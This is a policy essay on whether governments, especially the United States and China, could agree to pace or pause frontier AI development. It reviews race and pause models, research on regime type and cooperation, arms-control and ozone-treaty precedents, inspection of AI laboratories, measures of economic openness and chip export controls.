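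The two states in the model differ only in their lead. Both lose equally by coming second and consider disaster equally bad, so the model cannot describe a fearful state facing a relaxed one. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but they report that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models beliefs about costs and timelines. The model also omits regime type, although Roussel and colleagues mention that America's four-year presidential cycle may favor short-term decisions over a state's long-term interest.

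Some argue that conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because concern about AI has been rising since 2023. Much of their evidence comes from open letters, American opinion polls and the early summits on AI safety. It provides little information about how the Chinese government views the danger, and President Trump's opposition to global regulation suggests that public concern has not determined American policy. A moratorium would require both governments to give great weight to the harm a disaster would cause.

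### Keeping pace with safety

In September, company leaders called for slowing AI development until safety work catches up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models that proposal. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed below 1.

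The firms face no danger while both stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable one passes it, both face a chance of disaster per unit of time, which can grow as that firm advances further. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

The outcome depends on the model's effective hazard, which sums up the risk of racing from the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, the threshold rises at half of full speed, and a firm's own progress affects its profits twice as much as its rival's progress does. The outcome then changes at effective hazards of 0.5 and 1.

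- Below 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. Both firms would rather accept the risk than give up the extra growth.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing (keeping level with the threshold) are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Even against a rival that always races, a firm gains by slowing down for a while.

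Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, then races again. If the rival never slows, the firm's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is small, but a profit-maximizing firm that expects its rival not to slow in response would still race from the start.

More intense competition can make pacing possible at a lower risk. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress, α is the effect of a firm's own progress on its profits, and β is the harm from its rival's progress. A larger β lowers only the first cutoff, because racing together becomes less profitable when each firm's progress hurts the other more. This also widens the range in which both racing and pacing are possible, where firms will pace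 only if they have some reason to expect restraint from each other.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder in this middle range of risk. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, six months after building it. If safety advances half as fast as capabilities can, a firm that secretly races gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, the firm benefits from cheating despite the race that follows. Pacing fails at low risk however short the delay is, but can survive any delay at high risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by reporting on unreleased models.

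In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm can be ahead of the other, but both face the same hazard and are equally patient. Greater patience helps pacing if the hazard grows as the race advances, because patient firms give more weight to later dangers. This result assumes that both firms become more patient, so it does not show what happens when a patient government faces an impatient one. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China, but its players care only about profit. Values could enter only by changing how much each party gains from its own progress or loses from its rival's.

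### How long a pause could last

A pause that works at the start may fail later. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. During a pause, both stop advancing their AI models but continue safety research, and their stocks of computing power keep growing. A country that starts cheating late in the pause has more computing power and can move faster, so its rival has less time to respond.

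In the main example, a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader. If it began cheating 12 months into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and if it began after 24 months, it would need 5.7. The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, so the leader could look just as far ahead while its position became much less secure.

Monitoring deters cheating by giving the other country a chance to find out and restart its own program in time. In the example, each country's payoff is 2.5 for a mutual pause, 3.2 for cheating undetected, 1 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. With these numbers, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to remove the gain from cheating. The less time a country has to respond, the more intensive monitoring must be, and neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from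 avoiding a race. At the assumed price, they can afford enough monitoring only while the response time is at least 6.9 months, which is the case until month 18.9.

The date is sensitive to the assumptions, as Gan's variations on the example show:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
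| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |
| Leader would win 60 per cent of control in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

A pause is harder to achieve between countries with similar computing power because the follower catches up sooner. Cheaper monitoring can make up for this, and halving its cost could allow a pause to start even between countries with equal computing power. When the leader has better prospects in a race, the pause is shorter because the follower gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to cheat. When the follower has slightly better prospects, with the leader expecting 45 per cent of control, the pause can hold until month 25.7.

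Gan presents the 18.9 months as an illustration, not a forecast. In the calculation, computing power doubles every six months, and the leader always has 12 months to gain from secret cheating before the follower must respond. Findings of cheating are public and never wrong. Overtaking the paused leader counts as a decisive success, although in the underlying model the leader would restart at month 36 and still reach the most advanced stage of AI first. No evidence supports the payoffs, in which each country values control over the technology four times as much as survival without it.

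A conflict of values could enter the model through the value each country places on control. If both countries put it at 6 instead of 4, because each found the prospect of the other's control harder to accept, Gan's formulas would require a response time of 8.6 months, and the pause could hold only until about month 12. The model does not measure regime or ideology, so it cannot show which pairs of countries have the higher value. It also assumes that both countries assess the risk of disaster in the same way.

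A greater fear of disaster can weaken the agreement. The payoffs in the example assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but Gan bases the rest of the model on a scenario with an 80 per cent chance. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race if it catches the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research makes a race less dangerous over time, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes believable. The pause can then hold until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive.

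## Differences in political regime

How long two governments can hold back from a race depends partly on how much each fears the other's victory. Models of such races don't specify which governments would fear it most. One guess is that democracies and autocracies distrust each other more than they distrust governments of their own type. If so, an agreement that included both the United States and China would be harder to reach, or would require less of its members, than one among governments of the same type. Political scientists have tested this idea mainly on trade agreements and membership of international organisations.

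### Four categories, usually reduced to two

The V-Dem Institute, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, sorts governments into four categories:

- A closed autocracy, such as China, holds no multiparty elections for its chief executive or legislature.
- An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are not free and fair.
- An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections and protects the freedoms they depend on, such as free speech.
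- A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that can restrain the executive.

According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), most people live in autocracies.

Most statistical studies merge the categories into two. *Autocratic and Democratic Clubs* (Tallberg and Vikberg, 2025) groups both kinds of democracy together and both kinds of autocracy together. Others set a cutoff on a continuous score. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) classifies a state as a democracy if it scores above 0.5 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. Researchers often count a score of 17 or more as democratic on Polity, an older 21-point index.

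The choice of index matters most for countries near the line between democracy and autocracy. V-Dem has classed India as an electoral autocracy for several years, while Polity continued to score it as a democracy. An agreement between India and Britain could therefore count as one between two democracies or as one between a democracy and an autocracy.

The two-way split also groups very different governments together. A ruler whose party leadership can remove him is more constrained than a personal dictator, and some scholars think autocracies of the same subtype cooperate because they understand each other's constraints. The split also misses democracies that weaken for years without being reclassified as autocracies. Tallberg and Vikberg repeated their analysis with V-Dem's continuous index and got similar results, so the crude split probably did not create their main finding. But the index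 measures elections, and two autocracies with equally bad elections can differ in how far anyone restrains the ruler.

### Why regime might matter

One argument is that democracies make more credible promises, because courts, parliaments and elections limit what their leaders can do, and breaking an agreement may hurt those leaders more. Mansfield and Milner (2010), in *Regime Type, Veto Points, and Preferential Trading Arrangements*, argue that democratic leaders also have a reason to want such limits. When the economy does badly, voters can't easily tell whether the government caused it by protecting favoured industries or was just unlucky. Other members of a trade agreement have a reason to publicise any breach, so a leader who keeps to the agreement has some evidence of good behaviour. Autocrats have less to fear from voters, so this evidence is less useful to them.

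Domestic constraints can also prevent a government from making a promise at all. A veto player is a person or institution whose consent a government needs to change policy, such as a coalition partner or a second chamber of parliament. The more veto players there are, the more likely it is that one represents a group that would lose from the agreement. Democracies usually have more veto players than autocracies, but autocracies can have them too, since a dictator may need the army's consent.

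Political regime may also affect how open a state is to inspection. A free press, an opposition and independent courts make it harder for a government to hide a breach, so other states can learn a good deal without sending inspectors. Tallberg, Sommerer and Squatrito (2016), in *Democratic memberships in international organizations*, found that international organisations became more open when democracies carried more weight in them, especially where a majority could adopt the reforms. That finding concerns the openness of the organisations themselves, and a government that supports open meetings can still refuse to let foreign inspectors into a weapons plant.

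Governments may also cooperate to protect their own kind of regime. Democracies send election monitors and support new democracies, while autocracies help each other resist protests and foreign criticism. *Five Questions on How Dictators Clubs Are Defending Autocracy*, an interview published by the University of California research institute IGCC, reports that membership in highly autocratic clubs such as the Gulf Cooperation Council raises a regime's chance of survival more than sixfold. Some of that difference could reflect which regimes join, since the Gulf monarchies also have oil money that could help them survive.

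The last argument is about shared identity. Democracies may regard one another as members of a community and suspect outsiders of aggressive motives. Autocracies may unite around stability and non-interference. This argument depends most directly on values, because a democracy that distrusted autocracies on principle would still distrust them if an agreement divided the gains equally.

### Who joins with whom

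Tallberg and Vikberg study regime sorting, the tendency of states to join organisations whose members have the same kind of regime. In 2010 every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, was a democracy, and every member of the Intergovernmental Authority on Development in East Africa was an autocracy. Of the 214 informal organisations (those without a binding founding treaty) active that year, 53 had only democratic members and nine had only autocratic ones. But neighbours and allies often have similar regimes, so these organisations could have formed without states choosing partners by regime.

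The dataset used to test for deliberate choice covers 1925 to 2010, and each observation is one state, one organisation and one year. The analysis of joining has 240,433 observations and covers only regional organisations and the states in their region, so Belarus counts as a possible member of the European Union but not of the African Union. Fixed effects for each pairing of a state with an organisation control for permanent influences such as distance by comparing the pairing with itself over time. Fixed effects for each year control for events that affected every state at once. The model also controls for defence alliances, exports to members and the share of members from the state's own region.

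When a state moves from autocracy to democracy, its yearly chance of joining an all-democratic organisation rises by 0.8 percentage points. A move to autocracy raises its yearly chance of joining an all-autocratic one by 0.3 points. These increases are small, but joining is rare. In the model without fixed effects, an autocracy with no allies among the members has about a 0.5 per cent chance each year of joining an all-autocratic organisation. The share of members allied with a state would have to rise by 73 percentage points to have the same 0.8-point effect.

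The table shows percentage-point changes in the yearly chance of joining. The first two rows are the paper's estimates, and the other two are sums of its coefficients.

| Change | Whole period | Cold War | After the Cold War |
|---|---|---|---|
| State becomes democratic, organisation is all-democratic | +0.8 | +1.9 | +0.8 |
| State becomes autocratic, organisation is all-autocratic | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
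| Organisation goes from all-autocratic to all-democratic, state is a democracy | +0.1 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| Organisation goes from all-autocratic to all-democratic, state is an autocracy | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

Tallberg and Vikberg expected sorting by regime to be stronger in the Cold War, when the two rival powers had opposite regimes, and it was. The lower rows suggest that the source of sorting also changed. In the Cold War, democracies were much more likely to join democratic organisations than autocratic ones. Since then, their rate of joining has hardly varied with the members' regimes, while autocracies have joined less often as organisations became more democratic.

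Existing members of an international organisation usually have to admit an applicant, and some organisations require applicants to be democracies. Romania joined the Council of Europe in 1993, soon after its democratic reforms, and the Council would not have admitted the dictatorship that preceded them. Figures on joining therefore do not show that autocracies now avoid democracies, because they do not distinguish an autocracy that stays away from one that the members would turn down. The difference matters for AI because the founders of an accord could choose not to require democracy.

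States showed no comparable tendency to leave organisations whose members had a different regime. Tallberg and Vikberg suggest that states avoid joining organisations they expect to leave, which would hide any such tendency. The finding is still mildly encouraging for an agreement between different regimes, since the usual difficulty seems to be getting them to join.

The result for trade is less settled than the paper's summary implies. In the main model, the share of a state's exports that goes to members has no significant effect on joining, but in separate models for the Cold War and the years after it, the effect is positive and significant. After the Cold War, a 10 percentage point increase in that share is associated with an increase of about 0.26 points in the yearly chance of joining, which is larger than the effect of an equal increase in the share of allies. Tallberg and Vikberg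 suspect that errors in the trade data contributed to the null result in the main model. The study is therefore poor evidence that regime matters and trade does not.

Alliances are another rival explanation. Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club?* describes an analysis of more than 200 economic organisations, which found that states were more likely to share membership with their allies and with states that voted like them at the United Nations. The sorting study controls for formal defence pacts but not for looser political friendships, so some of the apparent preference for similar regimes could be a preference for friends.

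Most importantly, the study measures only whether states join an organisation, not how deeply members cooperate or whether they keep their promises. It gives an organisation that collects fishing statistics the same weight as one that inspects factories. Sorting was slightly stronger in organisations founded on binding treaties than in informal ones, which is consistent with states choosing partners more carefully when more is at stake.

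The sorting paper is also still a conference draft. The publication list in Tallberg's *Curriculum Vitae* (March 2026) has no journal version. Fairley and colleagues mention an extension of the data to 2023, which again shows separate clubs and shows that they have become more common.

### Elections, veto players and depth

Research on trade agreements comes closer to measuring depth. *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2002) argued that elections make leaders more cooperative on trade. According to Tallberg and Vikberg's summary, the study found that pairs of democracies were particularly likely to conclude preferential agreements, in which members give each other better access than they give outsiders. Mansfield and Milner later examined such agreements from 1950 to 2005, treating each country's decision to ratify with each possible partner as a separate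 observation. They found that more democratic states were more likely to ratify and that states with more veto players were less likely to.

Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2008), in *Democracy, Veto Players and the Depth of Regional Integration*, studied the depth of the agreements, ranking five types from preferential access for selected goods to an economic union with shared fiscal and monetary policies. Their data cover all pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, or 339,910 pair-years. They scored regimes on the Polity index and measured veto players with a separate index, which rises when other branches of government can block the executive and when different parties control the branches.

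The table shows roughly how many times more likely one kind of pair was than another to form each type of agreement. The first two columns of figures use the lowest and highest numbers of veto players found in both democracies and autocracies.

| Type of agreement | Democracies compared with autocracies, few veto players | Democracies compared with autocracies, many veto players | Democracies with few veto players compared with democracies with many |
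|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential access for some goods | 14 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Free trade area | 15 | 1.25 | 11 |
| Customs union | 17 | 1.25 | 12 |
| Common market | 25 | 1.3 | 15 |
| Economic union | 50 | 1.4 | 32 |

Democracy helps most with the deepest agreements, but nearly all of this advantage disappears when there are many veto players. The large ratios partly reflect how rare these agreements are. For economic unions, a 32-fold increase means going from virtually no new pairs a year to about two. In autocracies, by contrast, having more veto players makes an agreement five to six times more likely, whatever its depth. Mansfield and colleagues suggest that autocrats may use the gains from trade to buy off people who could block them.

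Mansfield and colleagues measured an agreement's depth by what its treaty proposed, and some of the common markets in their data never came about. They found similar results, however, after dropping agreements whose members' trade had not grown. Allies were also about two and a half times more likely than other states to form a free trade area and three and a half times more likely to form a common market.

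The electoral argument would apply to AI only if voters cared about safety and could not judge it for themselves. The second condition seems easy to meet. An agreement that provides for outside evaluators might then help a government show that it had not let developers neglect safety. It is much less clear whether voters would reward this as they reward a healthy economy.

### Autocracies cooperate too

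Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, agreed that similar institutions help states cooperate but argued that this is true of autocracies too. As Tallberg and Vikberg describe the argument, two autocrats can both change course easily, so each will accept arrangements that a democracy would avoid. Leeds found more cooperation between two autocracies than between an autocracy and a democracy. If this holds for AI, the prospects for agreement between the United States and China are worse than they would be if democracies were simply better partners, because the two countries form a mixed pair.

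More recent work also weakens the idea that democracies are cooperative by nature. Fairley and colleagues counted the formal organisations that each state belonged to between 1816 and 2023. Over the whole period, a rise of 0.1 in a state's democracy score was associated with about one extra membership. The average state had 68 memberships in 2023. When they repeated the test in overlapping 11-year windows, the relationship held in the 1940s and 1950s and from the 1970s to the 1990s, but generally not before 1945 or since 2000.

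Democracies had elections and parliaments in all of those decades, so these features can't by themselves explain why the relationship appears in some periods and not others. States becoming more democratic founded new organisations in the first strong period and mostly joined existing ones in the second. Autocracies caught up later. Scholars at a 2025 workshop run by Stockholm University's Democracy, Autocracy, and International Cooperation (DEMCOOP) project came to the similar view that autocracies appear to cooperate more than earlier theories predicted.

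### Arms control between opposed regimes

Opposed regimes can make serious agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did repeatedly during the decades when regime sorting was at its strongest. In 1963, they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991.

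Regime still seems to have affected what the two governments could agree on. The negotiators in 1963 had also wanted to ban underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. The United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. They settled on a ban that each side could check from outside the other's territory, and underground testing went on for decades. The Soviet government had more to lose from the same inspection because it could hide a good deal from foreigners, while the United States had a free press and published budgets.

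By 1987 the Soviet Union was willing to let American inspectors live next to a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. This was probably partly because interests had changed and an autocracy found inspections worthwhile, and partly because the regime itself was loosening under Mikhail Gorbachev. But the Communist Party still had a legal monopoly on power, so free elections were not a precondition for very intrusive inspection.

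These agreements were mostly bilateral, and both parties strongly feared nuclear war. They show that states with different regimes can reach a deep agreement, but not how many other agreements that difference prevented, because there is no complete record of treaties that were never concluded.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out gases that destroy the ozone layer, is closer to what is meant by an accord on AI. It went beyond a statement of principles by requiring countries to stop producing chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it that year, and every member of the United Nations had ratified it by 2009.

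The Montreal Protocol made a small adjustment for Soviet central planning, with a clause that let countries count factories already under construction and in their national plans. The larger dispute divided countries by income rather than regime. China, a one-party state, and India, which had an elected government, both stayed out at first because they wanted help with the cost of replacing the chemicals. In 1990 the members set up a fund of $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

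Other countries can also detect violations of the ozone treaty without sending inspectors. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and measurements from South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Cheap substitutes for many of the gases made the treaty easier to keep as well. A secret training run leaves no such distinctive trace in the atmosphere, and the most capable model has no obvious substitute.

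### Inspecting an AI laboratory

Inspectors at an AI laboratory might want to test unreleased models, read training records and count chips. A country's political openness affects such inspections more directly than the other proposed mechanisms do. An American employee who knew of a secret training run could go to a newspaper or to Congress, at some personal risk. Foreign governments would be less likely to hear about such a run in China, so they would depend more on inspectors and ask for more access. The Chinese government would therefore give up more secrecy than the American one, much as the Soviet government would have in 1963.

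Democracies have their own obstacles to inspection. Their AI developers are private companies with trade secrets and legal rights. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention provided for warrants when an owner refused to admit inspectors, and allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. An American administration that saw the country's AI laboratories as the source of a strategic lead might well want a similar right of refusal, and the other members would then want one too.

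How much regime protection matters would depend on what inspectors were allowed to examine. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen reveals little about how a government stays in power. A general search of training data might reveal how the government censors speech or monitors its citizens, so an autocracy would have good reason to resist it. Negotiators could avoid part of this problem by limiting inspectors to a list of dangerous capabilities, but a narrow test can miss a danger nobody thought to list.

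Good inspection would make credible promises less important, but only while inspectors had access. Either government could end that access. An autocrat may face little domestic resistance to doing so, while a democracy may elect a new leader who campaigned against the agreement. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of violations, from the INF Treaty in 2019.

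Shared identity could affect how each side interprets what inspectors find. Suppose inspectors discover chips that a laboratory failed to declare. A friendly government might accept this as a clerical mistake, while one that considered the other regime inherently deceitful would be more likely to treat it as cheating. Governments with different types of regime may therefore need more precise inspections than governments with similar ones to get the same reassurance, even when nobody is cheating.

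Domestic opponents may find it easier to block an agreement in Washington than in Beijing. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which never approved the 1979 SALT II arms control treaty and rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The more access an AI treaty gave inspectors, the more reason American developers would have to lobby senators to block it. A president could avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, but a successor could then withdraw without the Senate's approval, as President Trump did from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018.

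## Differences in economic openness

The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little with each other when they negotiated their arms treaties. The United States and China trade far more, including chips that Chinese developers use to train models. These ties could make an agreement on AI easier, because both governments would have something to lose, or harder, because each can threaten to cut the other off. Testing either idea requires a measure of economic openness, and the same countries rank very differently depending on which common measure is used.

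### Trade, legal barriers and composite scores

The simplest measure of economic openness adds a country's exports to its imports and divides the total by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces in a year. Singapore's trade was 326 per cent of its GDP in 2023, according to the World Bank's *Singapore Trade Indicators*. For the same year, HistorySaid's *Singapore*, a page on a data site, puts China at 36 per cent and the United States at 25 per cent. Only Sudan had a lower figure than the United States.

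Other measures cover legal barriers. The most familiar barriers are tariffs, or taxes on imports. Capital controls restrict the movement of money across borders, and economists often measure them with the Chinn-Ito index. In the latest edition, scores range from −1.94 for the most closed countries to 2.28 for the most open (Ito and Chinn, 2026, *Notes on The Chinn-Ito Financial Openness Index 2023 Update*).

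The KOF index, from a Swiss economic institute, combines many indicators into a score from 1 to 100. The Swedish Quality of Government Institute explains that the index covers economic, social and political globalisation and separates actual flows from legal rules. The world average is 60.65 in the 2025 edition, which uses 2023 data, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 72nd in globalization ranking*.

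| | United States | China | Netherlands | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade as a share of GDP, 2023 | 25% | 36% | Over 150% | 326% |
| Average standard tariff, 2023 | About 3% | About 7.5% | About 5% (EU tariff) | About 0% |
| Chinn-Ito index, end of 2023 | 2.28 | −1.25 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| KOF rank, 2022 or 2023 edition | 24th | 77th | Top ten | 20th |

The tariff row excludes the extra duties that the United States and China have put on each other's goods, which passed 100 per cent on both sides in April 2025 before the two governments agreed to cut them. The KOF ranks for the United States, China and Singapore come from Freudenberg Sealing Technologies' *KOF Globalization Index Ranking* (2023). The Dutch rank comes from the next edition of the index, as reported in the Swiss SME Portal's *Switzerland is a globalization champion*, which gives the Netherlands a score of 90.32. Ranks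 change slowly enough to compare the two editions fairly. In the 2017 edition, the United States was 27th and China 71st.

How much the United States and China differ in economic openness depends almost entirely on the measure. Their trade shares are 11 percentage points apart on a scale that runs past 300, but on the Chinn-Ito index the gap between them is 84 per cent of the gap between the most closed country and the most open. Respectable statistics can therefore support either the argument that the two are too different to agree or the argument that they are similar enough.

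### Why large economies look closed

The United States looks closed on the first measure mainly because it is large. A sale from California to Texas doesn't count as foreign trade, while a sale from the Netherlands to Belgium does. Suppose each of a country's ten regions sells 30 per cent of its output to the other regions and 5 per cent abroad, and buys as much as it sells. The country's trade is then 10 per cent of its GDP. If the regions became independent countries and nobody changed what they bought, each would have trade worth 70 per cent of its GDP.

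Singapore's trade can exceed 100 per cent of GDP because trade figures count the full price of goods, including parts that a factory imports and re-exports, while GDP counts only the value added in Singapore. Country size also affects the composite index. O-Mag's *KOF Index of Globalization 2017* attributes the modest ranks of large economies to their home markets, and the Swiss SME Portal notes that small countries tend to have closer economic ties with their neighbours.

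The Chinn-Ito index avoids the problem of size because it covers only rules. It combines International Monetary Fund data on four kinds of restriction: controls on capital transactions, controls on payments such as those for imports, multiple exchange rates, and requirements that exporters surrender their foreign earnings. But its scores are coarse. Nicaragua and Yemen have the same top score as the United States, and China shares its score of −1.25 with 58 other countries, including India and Brazil. The index is also a poor guide to when a country's policy changed. Indices of financial openness mostly move together in aggregate, but for individual countries the correlation between yearly changes in this index and in others can be as low as 0.01, according to Econbrowser's *Chinn-Ito Financial Openness Index, Updated to 2019* (2021).

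A more serious problem for AI is that the index leaves out some restrictions that governments impose for security. From 2005, the United States and several other rich countries reported controls connected with sanctions against terrorist states. Ito and Chinn counted most of these as no controls because they saw no evidence of a meaningful economic effect. That is reasonable in a study of financial development. But since January 2025 the United States has also restricted American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, and treating those restrictions the same way would leave the US score at 2.28.

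The KOF index is flawed in a different way for studying agreements because its political part counts the international organisations a country belongs to, according to *Singapore* on the data site The Global Economy. A finding that countries with high scores join more organisations would therefore be partly circular. Researchers can avoid this by using only the economic part, which gives trade and finance equal weight, according to Yicai Global's *Has Globalization Peaked?*.

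### Open weights and access for evaluators

In debates about AI, "open" can also describe an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers it learns in training) so that anyone can download, run and alter it. This sense has little to do with openness to trade or capital. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of leading models despite China's strict capital controls, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models private even though the United States has almost no such controls.

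Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release, with the developers' permission, although the weights remained private. When a developer publishes a model's weights, a foreign institute can test the model as much as it likes, but only after release. Publishing the weights doesn't give the institute access to training records or to models that the developer uses only internally.

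An accord would have to treat trade openness, evaluators' access to models, and the release of model weights separately. A government can reverse a tariff cut, and a developer can stop admitting evaluators, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. A duty to shut down a dangerous model would therefore be much less effective for open-weight models, whether the developer's home economy is open or closed.

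### What an open economy has to lose

Open economies may be more willing to join an accord because they have more to lose from exclusion. If members gave each other easier access to chips, cloud services and customers, staying outside would be expensive for a country that depends on trade. Trade as a share of GDP exaggerates how restrictive American policy is, but it correctly suggests that the United States would lose less than Singapore, relative to its income, if other countries shut it out.

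Open economies also have more practice with common rules. EU members accept shared product standards and the rulings of a shared court. But this practice does not guarantee support for such rules. The United States helped found the World Trade Organization and won many cases there, then blocked appointments to its appeals body until it stopped working in 2019.

A country's potential losses from exclusion also depend on which countries would exclude it. Trade between the United States and China fell from 3.6 per cent of world trade in 2015 to 2.7 per cent in 2024, and to 2.0 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025, according to NYU's Stern School of Business. Worldwide, however, the logistics company DHL (2026) estimates that only 4 to 6 per cent of trade and cross-border investment shifted away from geopolitical rivals over a decade, and more of the shifted trade went to neutral countries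 than to close allies. The two countries that matter most to an accord on frontier AI therefore have less to lose from a break with each other than they did ten years ago, although their national openness scores would barely reflect this change.

### When dependence makes a state wary

Economic ties can also turn a state against agreement. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks of finance and information tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with power over a hub can spy on other states or cut them off. A government that expects such treatment may prefer to build its own suppliers, even at great expense, before it accepts limits on what it can develop. *Economic Interdependence and War* (Copeland, 1996) argues that dependence encourages peace while a state expects trade to continue, but encourages conflict once it expects to lose access.

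A single openness score cannot show whether a state depends on others or they depend on it. MERICS (2024), a German institute that studies China, built an index of more than seventy components that measures China's importance to the world separately from the world's importance to China. The distinction matters in AI because two states may depend on each other for different products. Chinese developers want American-designed chips, while American manufacturers need rare earths, a group of metals refined mostly in China.

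Countries without a frontier developer depend on foreign models and on the data centres that run them. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, and European companies about 15 per cent. That year the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off its services to the court. Even so, the episode gave European governments reason to wonder whether they could lose access to American services in a serious dispute with Washington.

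A dependent government has reason to want common rules, because it is exposed to models that it cannot regulate where they are developed. But it may also hesitate to sign an accord that its supplier opposes. Open weights reduce this problem, since a government that has downloaded a model can keep running that version whatever the developer does later. It would still need chips to run the model, and it might never get the next version.

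### Do trading partners join more agreements?

*Economic Determinants of Free Trade Agreements* (Baier and Bergstrand, 2004) examined the 1,431 possible pairs among 54 countries in 1996 and predicted which had a free trade agreement from features such as distance, economic size and differences in capital per worker. The model correctly classified 85 per cent of the 286 pairs with an agreement and 97 per cent of the 1,145 without one. Agreements were most common where free trade would bring the largest gains, such as between large economies close to each other. This supports the idea that states join agreements when they have much to gain, but unlike a trade agreement, an AI safety accord might not directly offer gains from trade.

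*Racing to the Bottom?* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) examines a case closer to AI rules, the adoption of ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for managing environmental effects. It tracked how many organisations adopted the standard in each of 108 countries over seven years. Trade ties encouraged adoption when a country's main export markets had adopted the standard. This suggests that the rules customers follow matter, as well as how much a country sells abroad. The evidence that trade ties encourage countries to join international organisations in general is weaker, since exports to members had no clear effect in Tallberg and Vikberg's main model.

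All such findings are hard to interpret because agreements also create openness. *Do Free Trade Agreements Actually Increase Members' International Trade?* (Baier and Bergstrand, 2007) tracked trade among 96 countries from 1960 to 2000. After accounting for the fact that states choose their partners, it found that an agreement roughly doubled trade between two members after ten years, about five times the effect it found without that adjustment. Members of an agreement may therefore trade twice as much as similar countries outside it even if trade played no part in their decision to join.

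More trade among a bloc's members does not always mean more openness overall. In *The New Wave of Regionalism*, Mansfield and Milner (1999) distinguish trade creation, where members buy from a cheaper partner what they used to make at home, from trade diversion, where they stop buying from a cheaper outsider. They report wide agreement that trade blocs mostly created trade in the nineteenth century and mostly diverted it between the world wars, but no consensus about the blocs formed since. An AI supply arrangement could likewise increase trade in chips among its members while reducing their trade with outsiders.

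Reverse causation is less of a problem for predictions about a first global accord on frontier AI, because today's trade cannot result from an accord that does not yet exist. The little evidence so far shows no close link between a country's openness and the AI initiatives it joins. India has the same Chinn-Ito score as China, yet it is a partner in Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, alongside Britain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which all have the top score.

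### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed within the limits, and the Commerce Department tightened the limits a year later. Policy has been less consistent since. In April 2025 the government halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, but allowed them again within months. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, and has since licensed some sales.

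The Netherlands matters far more to these controls than its size suggests because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only manufacturer of the most advanced machines for printing chips. ASML has never shipped one of these machines to China, but the country's near-perfect openness scores do not reflect this.

China responded in October 2025 by announcing much broader licensing of its rare earth exports. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend their newest restrictions temporarily. Each had shown that it could hurt the other, which was enough to produce a trade truce but not a rule about AI.

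### Leverage or distrust

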